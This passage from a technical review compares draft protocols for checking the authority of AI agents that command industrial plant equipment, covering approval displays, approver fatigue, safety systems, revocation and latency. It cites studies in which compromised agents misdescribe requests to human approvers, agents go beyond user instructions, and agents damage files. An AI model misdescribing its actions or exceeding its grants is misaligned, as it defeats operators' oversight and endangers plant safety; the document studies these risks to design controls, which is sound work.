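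European rules for remote payments offer a precedent: they tie the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, require the payer to see both, and cancel the code if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this principle to agents and measures the effect of what the approver sees. In its simulations, a compromised agent misdescribed its request. The harmful action went through 54% of the time when the approver read the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the approver read a display that trusted software generated from the actual command.

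The improvement disappeared when the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation on the same screen. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%. Schrock allows an agent to state its reason in up to 280 characters of plain text, labelled as an unverified claim. The study's results suggest that a plant should consider leaving this reason out. But all the approvers in the study were programs, so the percentages measure the displays and can't predict how often an engineer would be fooled.

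### How often people catch a bad request

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made twelve decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
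|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row is closest to what an approval receipt binds. People who saw the exact action still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests, because what made a request unsafe often lay in earlier steps. "Open Q7" has the same weakness, since it describes the action exactly but doesn't mention the standby pump. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the study gives better support for showing more information than for any particular arrangement of it.

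People who use agents every day may pay less attention than volunteers in a short experiment, who expect to make decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they do review some things.

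Anthropic's controlled test is more informative. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers also had no real project to protect, so engineers responsible for a live plant may well do better. It is harder to blame low stakes for the decline within a session, because the stakes did not change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

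Other studies have found similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let about 40% of those seven through. People who first set standing rules let about 60% through, mostly because they chose "ask me" for nearly every rule and then said yes when asked.

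Software practitioners who use agents described similar habits in a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which gives some hope that people will check rare and obviously serious requests carefully.

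Careless approval has also contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make its effect clear (some reports fell into both groups).

### What control rooms know about overload

Control rooms have dealt with a related problem for decades, because an alarm, like an approval request, interrupts an operator and requires a judgement. After lightning struck near the refinery at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994, operators faced an alarm every two to three seconds for several hours. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, several of them failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled, leading to an explosion.

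Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites guidance from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, that operators can manage fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset but find more than twenty hard to cope with. The standard ISA 18.2 recommends one or two alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

Researchers at Louisiana State University tested such limits on a pipeline simulator. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) found that performance dropped severely when the rate rose from ten alarms in ten minutes to twenty. Performance had been flat at one, two, five and ten, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. In later hour-long runs, alarms did not pile up badly until the rate reached thirty. These results show that there is a limit to how many alarms people can handle, though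 the exact number depends on the set-up.

The limit for approvals is probably lower. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision with their best display. At that rate, ten requests in ten minutes would take five and a half minutes of an operator's time, and the operator would also have to handle process alarms in the remaining time.

Operators also face automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. An agent's request encourages this more than an alarm does, because the agent has already chosen the action and the operator only has to agree. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the opposite error, in which operators rely too little on their alarm systems, and notes that accidents in process industries often follow inadequate responses to available alarms. With approvals,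 too little trust would mean refusing sound requests, as the volunteers did with about one harmless request in seven when they saw the consequences.

None of these studies tested control-room staff approving an agent's commands to equipment. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) came closer. It compared four groups in a simulated control room, one of which had an AI system to support decisions. But most of the 92 participants were chemical engineering students, and the task was to handle alarms.

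### Frequent and urgent requests

Schrock concedes that approval fails if people stop reading the requests. He tells users of the protocol to reserve approval for rare, high-risk actions and to use thresholds and lists of permitted actions for the rest. Morrison and Whiteside partly follow this advice in their risk classes, but they also recommend approval for Adjust actions. If an agent trims forty setpoints and opens two breakers in a shift, that recommendation would make the two important requests easy to miss among forty routine ones. The evidence favours leaving the routine changes to range limits.

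*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every approval request uses some of the reviewers' limited attention, so safety is greatest when people review only some of the risky actions. It also found that reviewers who rated 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A plant should therefore decide in its hazard analysis which actions need approval, instead of leaving the choice to each shift.

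A second approver helps only if the two people judge independently. If each approved 24% of unsafe requests, as with the best display in Hossain's study, both would approve about 6%. If each missed 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, both would miss about 75%. Two engineers who each assume the other has checked would do worse than this.

Plants can measure whether approvers are paying attention. Schrock suggests recording how long people take to sign, how often they refuse, and how they respond in drills that show them a mismatched request. Signing times of a second or two would be a warning. Drills provide better evidence than refusal rates, which may be low simply because a good agent gives people little to refuse. Approvers should agree to the drills in advance. An engineer who fails a drill has signed a real approval for a wrong action, so to keep that approval from being used, the plant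 could address drill requests to an audience that no evaluation point accepts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting errors, as well as rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

An approver may also have too little time to assess a request. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises setting alarms so that operators have enough time to respond before the situation escalates. The same principle applies to approvals. If a tank will overflow in 20 seconds, an engineer who needs 30 seconds to understand a request can only guess, and requiring a second signature adds more delay. An attacker could also invent an emergency to hurry the approver. For actions that can't wait for approval, the plant needs an automatic response designed in advance or an operator who can act directly.

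Neither draft prevents staff from saving time by signing approvals at the start of a shift. Both require approvals to expire, but neither sets a maximum duration, and the fifteen minutes in Schrock's example is only an illustration. An eight-hour approval for Q7 would pass all five binding rules, although the engineer would have signed it without knowing whether the plant would need the standby pump that afternoon.

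## Should an authority check ever block a safety action?

An evaluation point that refuses every command it can't verify will sometimes refuse a useful one. Morrison and Whiteside accept this because they assume the plant's own protection works independently of the agent. They say their design fails closed on authority but never on safety, and they forbid putting the check in the path of a safety function. Sharif takes nearly the opposite view, requiring credentials for emergency shutdown commands and even for the inputs of safety functions.

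### Protection that works without the agent

Suppose the controller PC-12 holds a vessel at 8 bar, and a safety-instrumented system (SIS) closes the feed valve if the pressure reaches 12 bar. An SIS is a separate control system used only for such safety functions. It consists of sensors, a logic solver (the computer that determines when to act) and final elements, such as the feed valve.

IEC 61511 is the functional-safety standard for process plants. In its first edition, which a second replaced in 2016, IEC (2003) requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the SIS and independent enough not to compromise it. The only exception is an ordinary control system that itself meets the safety standard. More detailed rules follow from this:

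- The two systems may exchange operating data, as long as the exchange doesn't weaken the SIS.
- They may share a sensor or valve only if a failure of ordinary control can't disable the safety function. If a fault in the shared device could also cause the dangerous pressure, the plant must first show that the overall risk is acceptable.
- Engineers must look for single causes that could defeat several protections, such as a deposit that blocks both a relief valve and an SIS sensor.
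- A manual control, such as an emergency stop button, must normally work the final elements without going through the logic solver.
- After a shutdown, the SIS normally holds the process in the safe state until a reset.

If the evaluation point refuses an agent's request to lower the setpoint of PC-12, none of this equipment is affected. The SIS still measures the pressure and closes the valve at 12 bar.

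A safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) sets how reliable it must be. A function that acts only when something goes wrong must fail less than once in 10 times at SIL 1, once in 100 at SIL 2, once in 1,000 at SIL 3 and once in 10,000 at SIL 4. IEC lets a plant claim that its ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most, unless that system meets the safety standard. An agent's commands pass through ordinary control, so the plant can't claim that the agent reduces risk by much either.

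### Essential functions in the security standard

IEC 62443-3-3, which lists security requirements for whole industrial control systems, sets a similar limit. According to its introduction, in CENELEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), security measures "should not have the potential to cause loss of essential services and functions", which include emergency procedures. The introduction adds that ordinary IT security measures, as often deployed, do have this potential.

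A security action may sometimes interrupt a non-essential function temporarily. Trimming steam use would usually be non-essential, so a plant could refuse an agent's commands to do it without breaking the principle. The standard's introduction only gives guidance, but the standard also has a clause headed "Support of essential functions", and its requirement to identify software and devices also takes those functions into account.

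EU-Rail's *Support for Essential Functions* (2026) reviews the security requirements for European rail equipment and marks 15 of them as harmful to availability. One requires a device to refuse a connection when the device has no valid revocation data. The same rule stopped the breaker command at 10:14 in the factory example. EU-Rail's remedy is a process for revoking certificates within a set time, but that doesn't help a device whose revocation data is out of date. EU-Rail has a better remedy for locked operator screens, which is that any screen controlling an essential service must have a manual override for a supervisor.

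### The case for keeping credentials out of the safety path

Morrison and Whiteside require that any safety action a plant would take automatically remain possible when every network, DNS resolver and consent service is unreachable. They apply this to safety instrumented systems, emergency shutdowns, hardware interlocks and protective relays. They mainly argue that a safety function that depends on an identity check becomes unavailable when the identity system fails. A fire or a cyberattack could cause the emergency and disable the identity system at the same time.

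Sharif sets minimum trust levels for all inputs to safety functions:

| Safety function | Minimum trust level | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | L2 | None |
| SIL 2 | L3 | Verification of two signatures |
| SIL 3 | L4 | Keys locked in hardware, verification by two gateways |
| SIL 4 | L4 | Keys locked in hardware, triple redundancy in gateway verification, formal verification of the signing software |

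In oil and gas plants, emergency shutdown commands also need L4 and verification by two gateways. If a gateway fails, it must block all traffic, and a redundant gateway must take over within 100 milliseconds. The gateway's physical-key bypass would help an operator during a long outage, but not an automatic shutdown that has to act before anyone reaches the key.

The credentials may be a weaker point than the gateway hardware. Sharif requires 99.999% availability, so a gateway would be out of service for about one in 100,000 demands. If a shutdown needs two such gateways to agree, one of them would be unavailable for about two in 100,000. That is only 2% of the failures that SIL 3 allows, but 20% of those that SIL 4 allows. These figures leave out credential failures. An expired certificate at the plant's certificate authority could invalidate every passport at once, and a second gateway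 would reject them too.

Sharif requires a gas detector's readings to carry at least an L2 passport, so that an attacker can't send false "no gas" readings. In the draft's example of a sensor network, the message broker drops any reading that fails a check and raises an alert. If the broker handled gas readings the same way and the detector's passport had expired, it would drop a genuine gas warning before it reached the safety function.

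Putting a gateway in the shutdown path also creates a certification problem. If an SIS performs other functions, IEC treats all hardware and software that could harm a safety function as part of the SIS. By the same reasoning, the gateway would become part of the SIS, along with the clock, certificates and revocation list it relies on. Sharif partly accepts this by asking for formal verification of the signing software at the higher levels, but the draft doesn't extend that to the certificate authority.

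### The case for protecting safety equipment with credentials

A safety device can cause harm if the wrong party controls it. In Sharif's relief-valve example, a compromised agent asks to open the valve, and an unprotected PLC would carry out the command. The valve requires L4 and the agent has only L1, so the gateway blocks the command and alerts security staff and the plant manager.

Opening a relief valve lowers the pressure in a vessel, but may still be unsafe because it releases the vessel's contents. IEC requires engineers to identify states that are safe individually but create a hazard together, such as several relief valves discharging into one flare system (which burns off waste gas). A compromised agent could overload the flare by opening six valves, even though each valve would be in its own safe position.

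The strongest argument for Sharif's position is that exempting every command to safety equipment from the check would leave some of a plant's most dangerous devices the least protected. To guard against misuse of a valid L4 passport, Sharif would also look for unusual behaviour and require two authorisations for safety-critical commands at SIL 3 and above.

### Where the two drafts really disagree

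Morrison and Whiteside object that rejecting a safety-classified command because of the agent's trust level puts an identity check in the safety path. The relief-valve example doesn't fit that description well, because the agent chose to open the valve and no safety function had triggered the command. Under their definitions, this is a control action with a safety consequence, so their evaluation point would require a complete envelope and a person's approval. Both designs would stop the compromised agent, and theirs would also stop an L4 agent without approval.

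The main disagreement is over safety functions that act by themselves. Sharif's rules for safety-function inputs make no exception for them, and the draft also refers to gateways "for protection systems" in power grids. Morrison and Whiteside have the better argument on this point, because when the SIS measures 12 bar and closes the feed valve, no agent has sent a command and there is nobody whose authority the plant needs to check.

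Das agrees that trip logic, which decides when to shut the process down, should stay out of the authority check. Das considers the check irrelevant if the safety instrumented system (SIS) would block a state, but an agent's write still needs authority if the SIS would allow it.

The table compares how the three drafts treat four events. Some entries are readings of general rules, because the drafts don't discuss every case.

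| Event | Morrison and Whiteside | Sharif | Das |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SIS closes a valve because of its own measurement | No check allowed | Inputs need a minimum trust level | Outside the check |
| An agent asks to open a relief valve | Full envelope with a person's approval | L4 | Single-use authority |
| An agent asks for an emergency shutdown | Unclear | L4 and two gateways in oil and gas | Single-use authority |
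| An agent asks to bypass a protection | Full envelope with a person's approval | L4, as a safety-critical command | A separate authority for the override |

Rail equipment suggests that safety links can sometimes use credentials. EU-Rail lets equipment use certificates on safety-related connections with two channels, but after a renewal the equipment must reconnect only one channel at a time so that the other stays in service. Equipment that controls physical outputs must also be able to set them to a predetermined state, usually the safe one, if it can't keep operating normally. If a lost connection triggers that state, a faulty certificate can cause an unnecessary stop without blocking a needed one.

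A plant could treat its gas detector the same way. If a reading had an expired passport, the safety system would treat the detector as faulty rather than drop the reading. The IEC already requires plants to respond to a dangerous fault by either bringing the process to a safe state or keeping it safe during the repair. An unverified reading could then add a reason to shut down but could not remove an existing one.

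Shutting equipment down when a credential check fails works only where stopping is safe. It would be a poor choice for a pump that cools a hot reactor, for example. It also produces false shutdowns, and an attacker could cause more of them by corrupting credentials. The IEC requires engineers to set a maximum rate for false shutdowns, so they would have to count credential failures towards that limit.

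### An emergency stop requested by an agent

Morrison and Whiteside list an emergency stop first among the actions their draft is meant for, because it needs a record linking the user, the command and the authorisation. They later exempt emergency shutdown from the check. These statements are compatible if the exemption covers only shutdowns that the plant's own protection system starts, and the check applies to stops that an agent requests.

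But under that reading, an emergency stop belongs in the State-change class and needs a person's approval, because it changes the state of the process with consequences for safety. An agent that detected a leak on a camera would have to wait for that approval before it could stop the pump. The draft also states that refusing a command on authority grounds must not prevent or delay a safety function. A refusal would arguably do so if the emergency shutdown depended on the agent's request.

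If every stop request were exempt from the authority check, anyone who could reach the evaluation point could shut down the plant by labelling a command as an emergency stop. Unneeded shutdowns can cause harm. Engineers should consider whether a safety action, needed or spurious, could create a new hazard, according to a note in the general functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, quoted in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*.

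Authorising the stop in advance would be better. The principal could sign a grant that lets a particular agent request one shutdown sequence that engineers have already analysed. The evaluation point would check the agent's signature and the grant using keys stored on site, without waiting for approval. If the check failed, it would sound an alarm so that an operator could press the hardwired stop button. The agent would have no permission to reset the SIS afterwards, so a false request would interrupt production but couldn't restart equipment.

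Morrison and Whiteside's current rules don't allow this, so they would have to exempt shutdown sequences that the plant has analysed from the approval requirement. Das's design would need fewer changes because it can already issue authority automatically. However, it has no special rule for stops, and a failed check can never become permission to change an output, even to turn something off.

A plant that lets an agent request a stop shouldn't rely on the agent to do so. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Another reason is that IEC counts an alarm as part of the SIS if the response to a dangerous fault in the SIS depends on an operator reacting to that alarm. By analogy,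 if the plant's safety depended on the agent noticing the leak, then the camera, the model and the network would all have to meet the safety standard. The agent's stop request is useful as an extra chance to catch a problem the designed protections miss.

### When a refusal adds to the danger

Suppose a reactor is heating up and the agent requests more cooling water. The evaluation point rejects the request because its revocation list is too old. If the temperature keeps rising, the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the reactor down at the limit, and the plant loses a batch. Morrison and Whiteside's assumption should work this way, but it has weak points.

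**The SIS may not cover the hazard.** An agent at a water works might ask to raise the chlorine dose because the incoming water has become dirtier. If the evaluation point refuses, the dose stays too low, and no safety function will correct it unless engineers have designed one for underdosing. Das points out that most harmful writes never reach a shutdown limit, and the same applies to refusing a useful write.

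**A sequence may stop halfway.** To send the flow to another tank, an agent might close valve A and then open valve B. If the evaluation point accepts the first command and refuses the second, the pump pushes against two closed valves. Neither decision is wrong on its own. A plant could avoid this by programming the PLC with a single command, "switch to tank B", that operates the valves in a safe order. The evaluation point would then accept or refuse the whole operation.

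**The last setpoint may be temporary.** An agent might raise a boiler setpoint to meet an hour of high demand and then be unable to lower it. The PLC would hold the higher value indefinitely. It would be safer for the PLC to return to a default value after an hour unless it receives a renewed command.

Refusals may also make the SIS act more often. The expected accident rate is roughly the number of times per year that the process needs the safety function, multiplied by the chance that the function fails. If a SIL 2 function fails once in 200 times and the process needs it once a year, it would fail when needed about once in 200 years. If refused corrections raise the need to ten times a year, it would fail when needed about once in 20 years, even though the SIS is as reliable as before.

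IEC requires engineers to list what they expect to trigger each safety function and how often. Before a plant lets an agent take over corrections, they should add refused commands to that list, because estimates based on years of operation without an agent may no longer hold. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes the same effect with an attacker. If the safety analysis assumes a reactor overheats once a year and an intruder makes it overheat daily, the wear on the equipment can invalidate the analysis.

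Operators are another fallback, but they need to know how to take over. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. It advises plants to make AI-enabled processes revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to update their safety procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail. Those procedures should list a refused command as one of these failures and include instructions for what the operator does next.

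### Commands that switch protection off

Staff sometimes have to bypass a safety function, for example to test a sensor without shutting down the plant. They may also change a shutdown limit or force an input, which makes the SIS use a fixed value instead of the measured one. Such commands go to safety equipment, but they reduce protection. If Morrison and Whiteside's exemption covered them, an agent could raise the vessel's shutdown limit from 12 to 20 bar without any check. Their definitions don't support that reading, since the exemption is for the safety function's own action. Adding a sentence to say that the exemption excludes commands sent to an SIS would remove the doubt.

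*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* shows that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard, requires access protection for bypasses and for changes to the safety program. Staff may force an input or output while the SIS is in service only under set procedures with access security, and the forcing must be announced or set off an alarm. Bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. But the standard gives no guidance on who should have access, so it doesn't settle whether an agent could qualify.

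Das treats an override as a separate kind of action, so authority to enable an output doesn't include authority to override an inhibit. The digest also covers the interlock flags, so the sink would reject a write if someone added a bypass flag after the write was authorised.

The 2017 TRITON attack shows why commands to a safety instrumented system (SIS) need protection. According to Sharif, the intruders impersonated a Triconex safety controller by sending unsigned commands to the SIS. The attack therefore reached the equipment that the other defences rely on to keep working.

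In the vessel example, an attacker who could change the SIS might remove the shutdown at 12 bar and leave everything else alone. PC-12 would still hold 8 bar, and the evaluation point would still refuse unauthorised commands. Staff might not notice the change until the pressure reached 12 bar and the feed valve stayed open. The attacker could cause an accident through ordinary control or wait for a fault. Refusing an agent's correction would no longer be safe, because nothing would act in its place.

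Signed commands would make such an attack harder, which supports Sharif's argument. But they wouldn't stop an attacker who took over an engineering workstation that is behind the gateway or holds a valid key. For agents, a simpler option is to give them no way to write to the SIS. An agent that needs to know the state of the SIS could receive it through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction.

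### Checking the result over a second channel

A valid envelope shows that an agent had authority for a command, but not that the right value reached the equipment. For functions at SIL 2 or above, Morrison and Whiteside advise plants to confirm the result over a channel independent of the command path, such as a separate measurement of the process. They recommend treating a mismatch as a fault for the plant's own safety logic to handle.

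Reading the value back through the same gateway may repeat the original mistake. Suppose PC-12 stores pressure in tenths of a bar, but the gateway's table lists hundredths. To set 8.0 bar, the gateway writes 800, which the controller interprets as 80 bar. The gateway then reads 800 back, divides by 100 and reports 8.0 bar. A pressure sensor with its own wiring would show the pressure rising past 8 bar.

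Morrison and Whiteside don't explain why they start at SIL 2. A likely reason is that functional-safety engineers expect more redundancy as the SIL rises. The 2003 edition of the IEC standard generally lets a SIL 1 function depend on a single sensor or valve, but requires a SIL 2 function to keep working after one such device fails. The 2016 edition relaxed this requirement for some functions. One fault can defeat a single command path, just as it can defeat a single sensor.

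The second channel detects a wrong value only after the controller has received it, and a slow process may take minutes to show the effect. If both channels use the same sensor and it drifts, as one did in the RISE kiln test, both would get wrong readings. Meeting a SIL target for the whole function requires much more than a second measurement, and Morrison and Whiteside leave that work to functional-safety engineers.

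The advice also assumes that an agent may command a function with a SIL 2 requirement. If a wrong command could stop that function from protecting the plant, the agent's command path would need the same scrutiny as the SIS. A plant could avoid this problem by letting agents command only ordinary control functions, and by using the separate measurement there too wherever a wrong value could do serious damage.

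## Can the check work offline and fast enough for a plant?

Morrison and Whiteside wrote their draft for plants that must keep critical services running through a long loss of outside connections, and they treat such a loss as the normal case. Governments ask for much the same. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut vital OT off from the internet and other networks for three months without interrupting critical services. Revised guidance published in July by CISA (2026) and the directorate has the same three-month target, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. While a plant is cut off, the evaluation point would have to check every agent command using only data inside the plant, and do so fast enough not to hold up the process.

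### Checking evidence with stored data

An evaluation point can verify a signature without a network if it has the message, the signature and the signer's public key. The plant therefore stores trust anchors in advance, which are the keys and log states that the evaluation point checks signatures against. While offline, the evaluation point can't detect whether somebody has replaced a key or withdrawn a permission since the last update. Morrison and Whiteside require each plant to declare a maximum age for its stored data and to refuse agent commands once the data passes that age. They don't suggest what the maximum should be.

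| Stored item | What an old copy may wrongly accept | What an old copy may wrongly refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's public key | A command signed with a stolen key that the owner has since replaced | A command signed with the agent's new key |
| Revocation list | A command from an agent, or under a grant, that somebody has since revoked | Every command, once the list passes its age limit |
| Approver directory | An approval from an engineer who has left | An approval from a newly appointed engineer |
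| Log checkpoint | A log that its operator has since rewritten | Proof of an entry made after the checkpoint |

The log checkpoint, a signed record of the log's state at one moment, is the hardest data to keep current. Every envelope must contain proof that the log already holds its audit record, so the log must be reachable before each command, even though Morrison and Whiteside write that the evaluation point needs no network path beyond the conduit when it evaluates an envelope. If an outside company runs the log, losing the connection to it immediately stops all agent commands, no matter how old the plant allows its other data to be.

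A plant that expects to be isolated therefore needs a log on site, which its own staff could rewrite more easily than a log kept elsewhere. To guard against this, the plant could give an outside party a checkpoint of the log before the isolation and prove afterwards that the log still contains everything recorded up to that checkpoint.

Updates reach an isolated plant slowly. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (2021) concludes that secure OPC UA connections in isolated plants depend on staff distributing certificates by hand. *Towards security recommendations for public-key infrastructures for production environments* (2021) suggests delivering revocation lists to offline devices with firmware updates. That would be much too slow for an agent if the plant updates firmware once a year. "Delta" lists are smaller because they contain only recent changes, but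 *Communication-efficient Certificate Revocation Management for Advanced Metering Infrastructure and IoT* (2019) explains that they depend on a full list, which also expires.

A revocation list that arrives on time may still not take effect. In laboratory tests for *Closing the Loop* (2026), a server that controls network access kept accepting a revoked certificate after reloading its configuration, because it read the revocation list only at startup. A plant could catch this fault by revoking a test agent's certificate and checking whether the evaluation point refuses the agent's next command.

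All these age limits depend on a clock. If an attacker sets the evaluation point's clock back, expired grants become valid again and an old revocation list looks recent. Even without an attack, a quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day. After 18 days it would be more than 30 seconds ahead, and a gateway with that clock and Sharif's 30-second limit would reject every message from an agent whose clock was right. Sharif requires authenticated time synchronisation but doesn't explain where an isolated plant would get the time. Such a plant would need its own time source.

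### How long a revoked agent could keep working

Suppose a plant accepts revocation data up to 24 hours old, and an agent may write ten times a minute, the limit in Sharif's example passport. If the supervisor revokes the agent just after an update, the evaluation point may not find out for 24 hours. In that time the agent could send 10 × 60 × 24 = 14,400 commands. Other limits give these results:

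| Maximum age of revocation data | Commands a revoked agent could send | Time a legitimate agent could work in a 90-day isolation without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 4,800 | 8 hours |
| 24 hours | 14,400 | 1 day |
| 7 days | 100,800 | 7 days |
| 90 days | 1,296,000 | 90 days |

A shorter age limit stops legitimate agents sooner when the network fails. *Hybrid Online Certificate Status Protocol with Certificate Revocation List* (2024) proposes hourly updates for smart grids. If a plant also set its age limit at one hour, a three-hour network fault would stop the agent for at least two hours. With a 24-hour limit, the agent could usually keep working through the same fault. Under either limit, an agent would have to stop during a three-month isolation.

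Sharif's target is much tighter. The plant's certificate authority broadcasts a signed revocation, and every gateway must receive it within one second. In that second, a revoked agent could send at most the ten writes it is allowed per minute. But Sharif's timeline starts when a security operator issues the revocation, so it leaves out the time staff need to notice a problem. If that takes a day, the agent could already have sent 14,400 writes.

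The one-second target also depends on a working network. When part of a power grid separates from the rest, Sharif requires gateways to keep using their stored revocation lists and sets no maximum age for those lists. The example passport lasts three months, so an agent revoked at the start of a long outage could send about 1.3 million commands before its passport expired.

Das limits each authority to one write and, in the example, to five seconds. Before issuing an authority, the first stage compares the request with the current "revocation epoch", a number that identifies the state of revocations. Once the first stage learns of a revocation, it stops issuing authorities, and any unused ones expire within five seconds. But the short lifetime limits only the delay between the two stages, so while the first stage is cut off from the source of revocations, it can keep issuing new authorities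 to a revoked agent.

The number of commands is a rough measure of harm, since one bad setpoint can ruin a batch. The agent's grants still limit which assets it can reach, and a person must still approve each State-change. An engineer on site may also know that somebody has revoked the agent named in a request. A plant that doesn't require approval for Adjust commands has good reason to set its shortest limit for them, because nobody sees them before they run. Morrison and Whiteside don't rule out different limits for different classes of command.

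Plants can avoid much of the trade-off by keeping the source of revocations inside the isolated network, as they could with Sharif's certificate authority. If they can't, staff could carry a signed list to the evaluation point each day. Grants that expire at the end of an eight-hour shift would limit the commands accepted under a revoked grant to 4,800, even if no revocation arrived. Under Morrison and Whiteside's rules, though, the evaluation point would still have to refuse such a grant if it couldn't determine whether the principal had revoked it. If an agent only saves energy, the simplest choice is to let it stop while the network is isolated and accept the lost savings.

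Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge that even with current revocation data, a command already sent to the equipment can't be recalled. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which tested its method on trading software with a simulated broker, found the same limit. Checking authority again just before submitting an order shortens the time in which the authority can go out of date, but the check and the order are still separate steps.

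An attacker could exploit that gap by holding back an accepted command and delivering it later. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) notes that IEC 61850 makes it optional for equipment to check for old commands. The envelope's maximum age therefore gives no protection between the evaluation point and the equipment, which is another reason to place the two close together.

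### The time budget on paper and in tests

Sharif allows a gateway to add at most 5 ms to each message, or 2 ms at the highest conformance level. The boiler example lists twelve checks that take 1.87 ms in total. Two signature verifications, one for the passport and one for the command, take 0.8 ms each, and the other ten checks take 0.27 ms together.

These are design figures. Sharif's draft names no hardware and reports no test, although its sample log entry records 1.87 ms as the verification time. That total excludes signing the reply, for which Sharif allows up to another 2 ms. At 1.87 ms per message, the required 10,000 messages a second would fully occupy about 19 processor cores. A gateway could cut 0.8 ms per message by caching passports it has already verified. Sharif requires this caching only of gateways for power-grid protection systems.

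Das estimates that the final check takes "well under 1-5 ms" on the machine that already sends the commands. The estimate covers computing a digest, making a comparison, marking the authority as used, and verifying a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed with a secret key that both sides share. Verifying a MAC takes much less computation than verifying a signature. Das reports no measurements either and tells implementers to measure the delay themselves.

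Measured times for verifying signatures vary widely. *Evaluation and Analysis of Standard Security Technology in V2X Communication* (2023), a study of vehicle communications, measured 0.777 ms for the type of signature Sharif uses, which supports the 0.8 ms figure. Tefek, Esiner and colleagues (2023), in *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems*, measured 2.5 ms on a BeagleBoard-X15, a low-cost computer chosen because it could sit in front of older industrial equipment. At that speed, the two verifications alone would use up Sharif's 5 ms.

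Small devices are slower still. In *Implementation of Ethereum Accounts and Transactions on Embedded IoT Devices* (2022), a closely related signature scheme running in software on a 180 MHz processor took up to 0.12 seconds to create a signature. Sharif lets devices with a 160 MHz processor sign messages themselves, and recommends but does not require a cryptographic accelerator.

Saving data so that it survives a power cut can take longer than verifying signatures. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026; not the Das who wrote the actuation draft) tested a way for PLCs to report the state of their software. On a Raspberry Pi 5, saving a small record this way took a median of 4.24 ms, and 7.37 ms or more in the slowest 1% of cases. An evaluation point needs such a write to record that an approval has been used. Adding the median to Sharif's 1.87 ms gives 6.11 ms, which exceeds the 5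 ms ceiling. The extra delay hardly matters for a command that needs approval, because it has already waited many seconds for a person to approve it.

The same experiments suggest a remedy for restored backups, which can make a used approval look unused. In 150 trials that restored old data, devices without special protection reused 19,200 sequence numbers. Devices that also kept a counter in a security chip, where a restored backup can't turn it back, detected the old data every time and reused none. Each update of the protected state took 15.77 ms, which is easily fast enough for approvals in a plant.

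A system in daily use gives some idea of the total delay. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's checks on more than 20 AI agents that help run its data-centre networks. Authorisation took 3.2 ms on average and no more than 8.1 ms in 99% of cases. Those agents don't command plant equipment, and the check differs from all three drafts, but the results show that a system can average less than 5 ms and still take longer than 5 ms fairly often.

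### Which messages can wait for a check

IEC 61850 divides substation messages into classes by how quickly they must arrive. *IoT Cloud-based Distribution System State Estimation* (2016) lists the limits, and the last column shows how much of each a 5 ms check would use:

| Class | Time limit | Typical messages | Share used by a 5 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT1 | 1,000 ms | Events and alarms | 0.5% |
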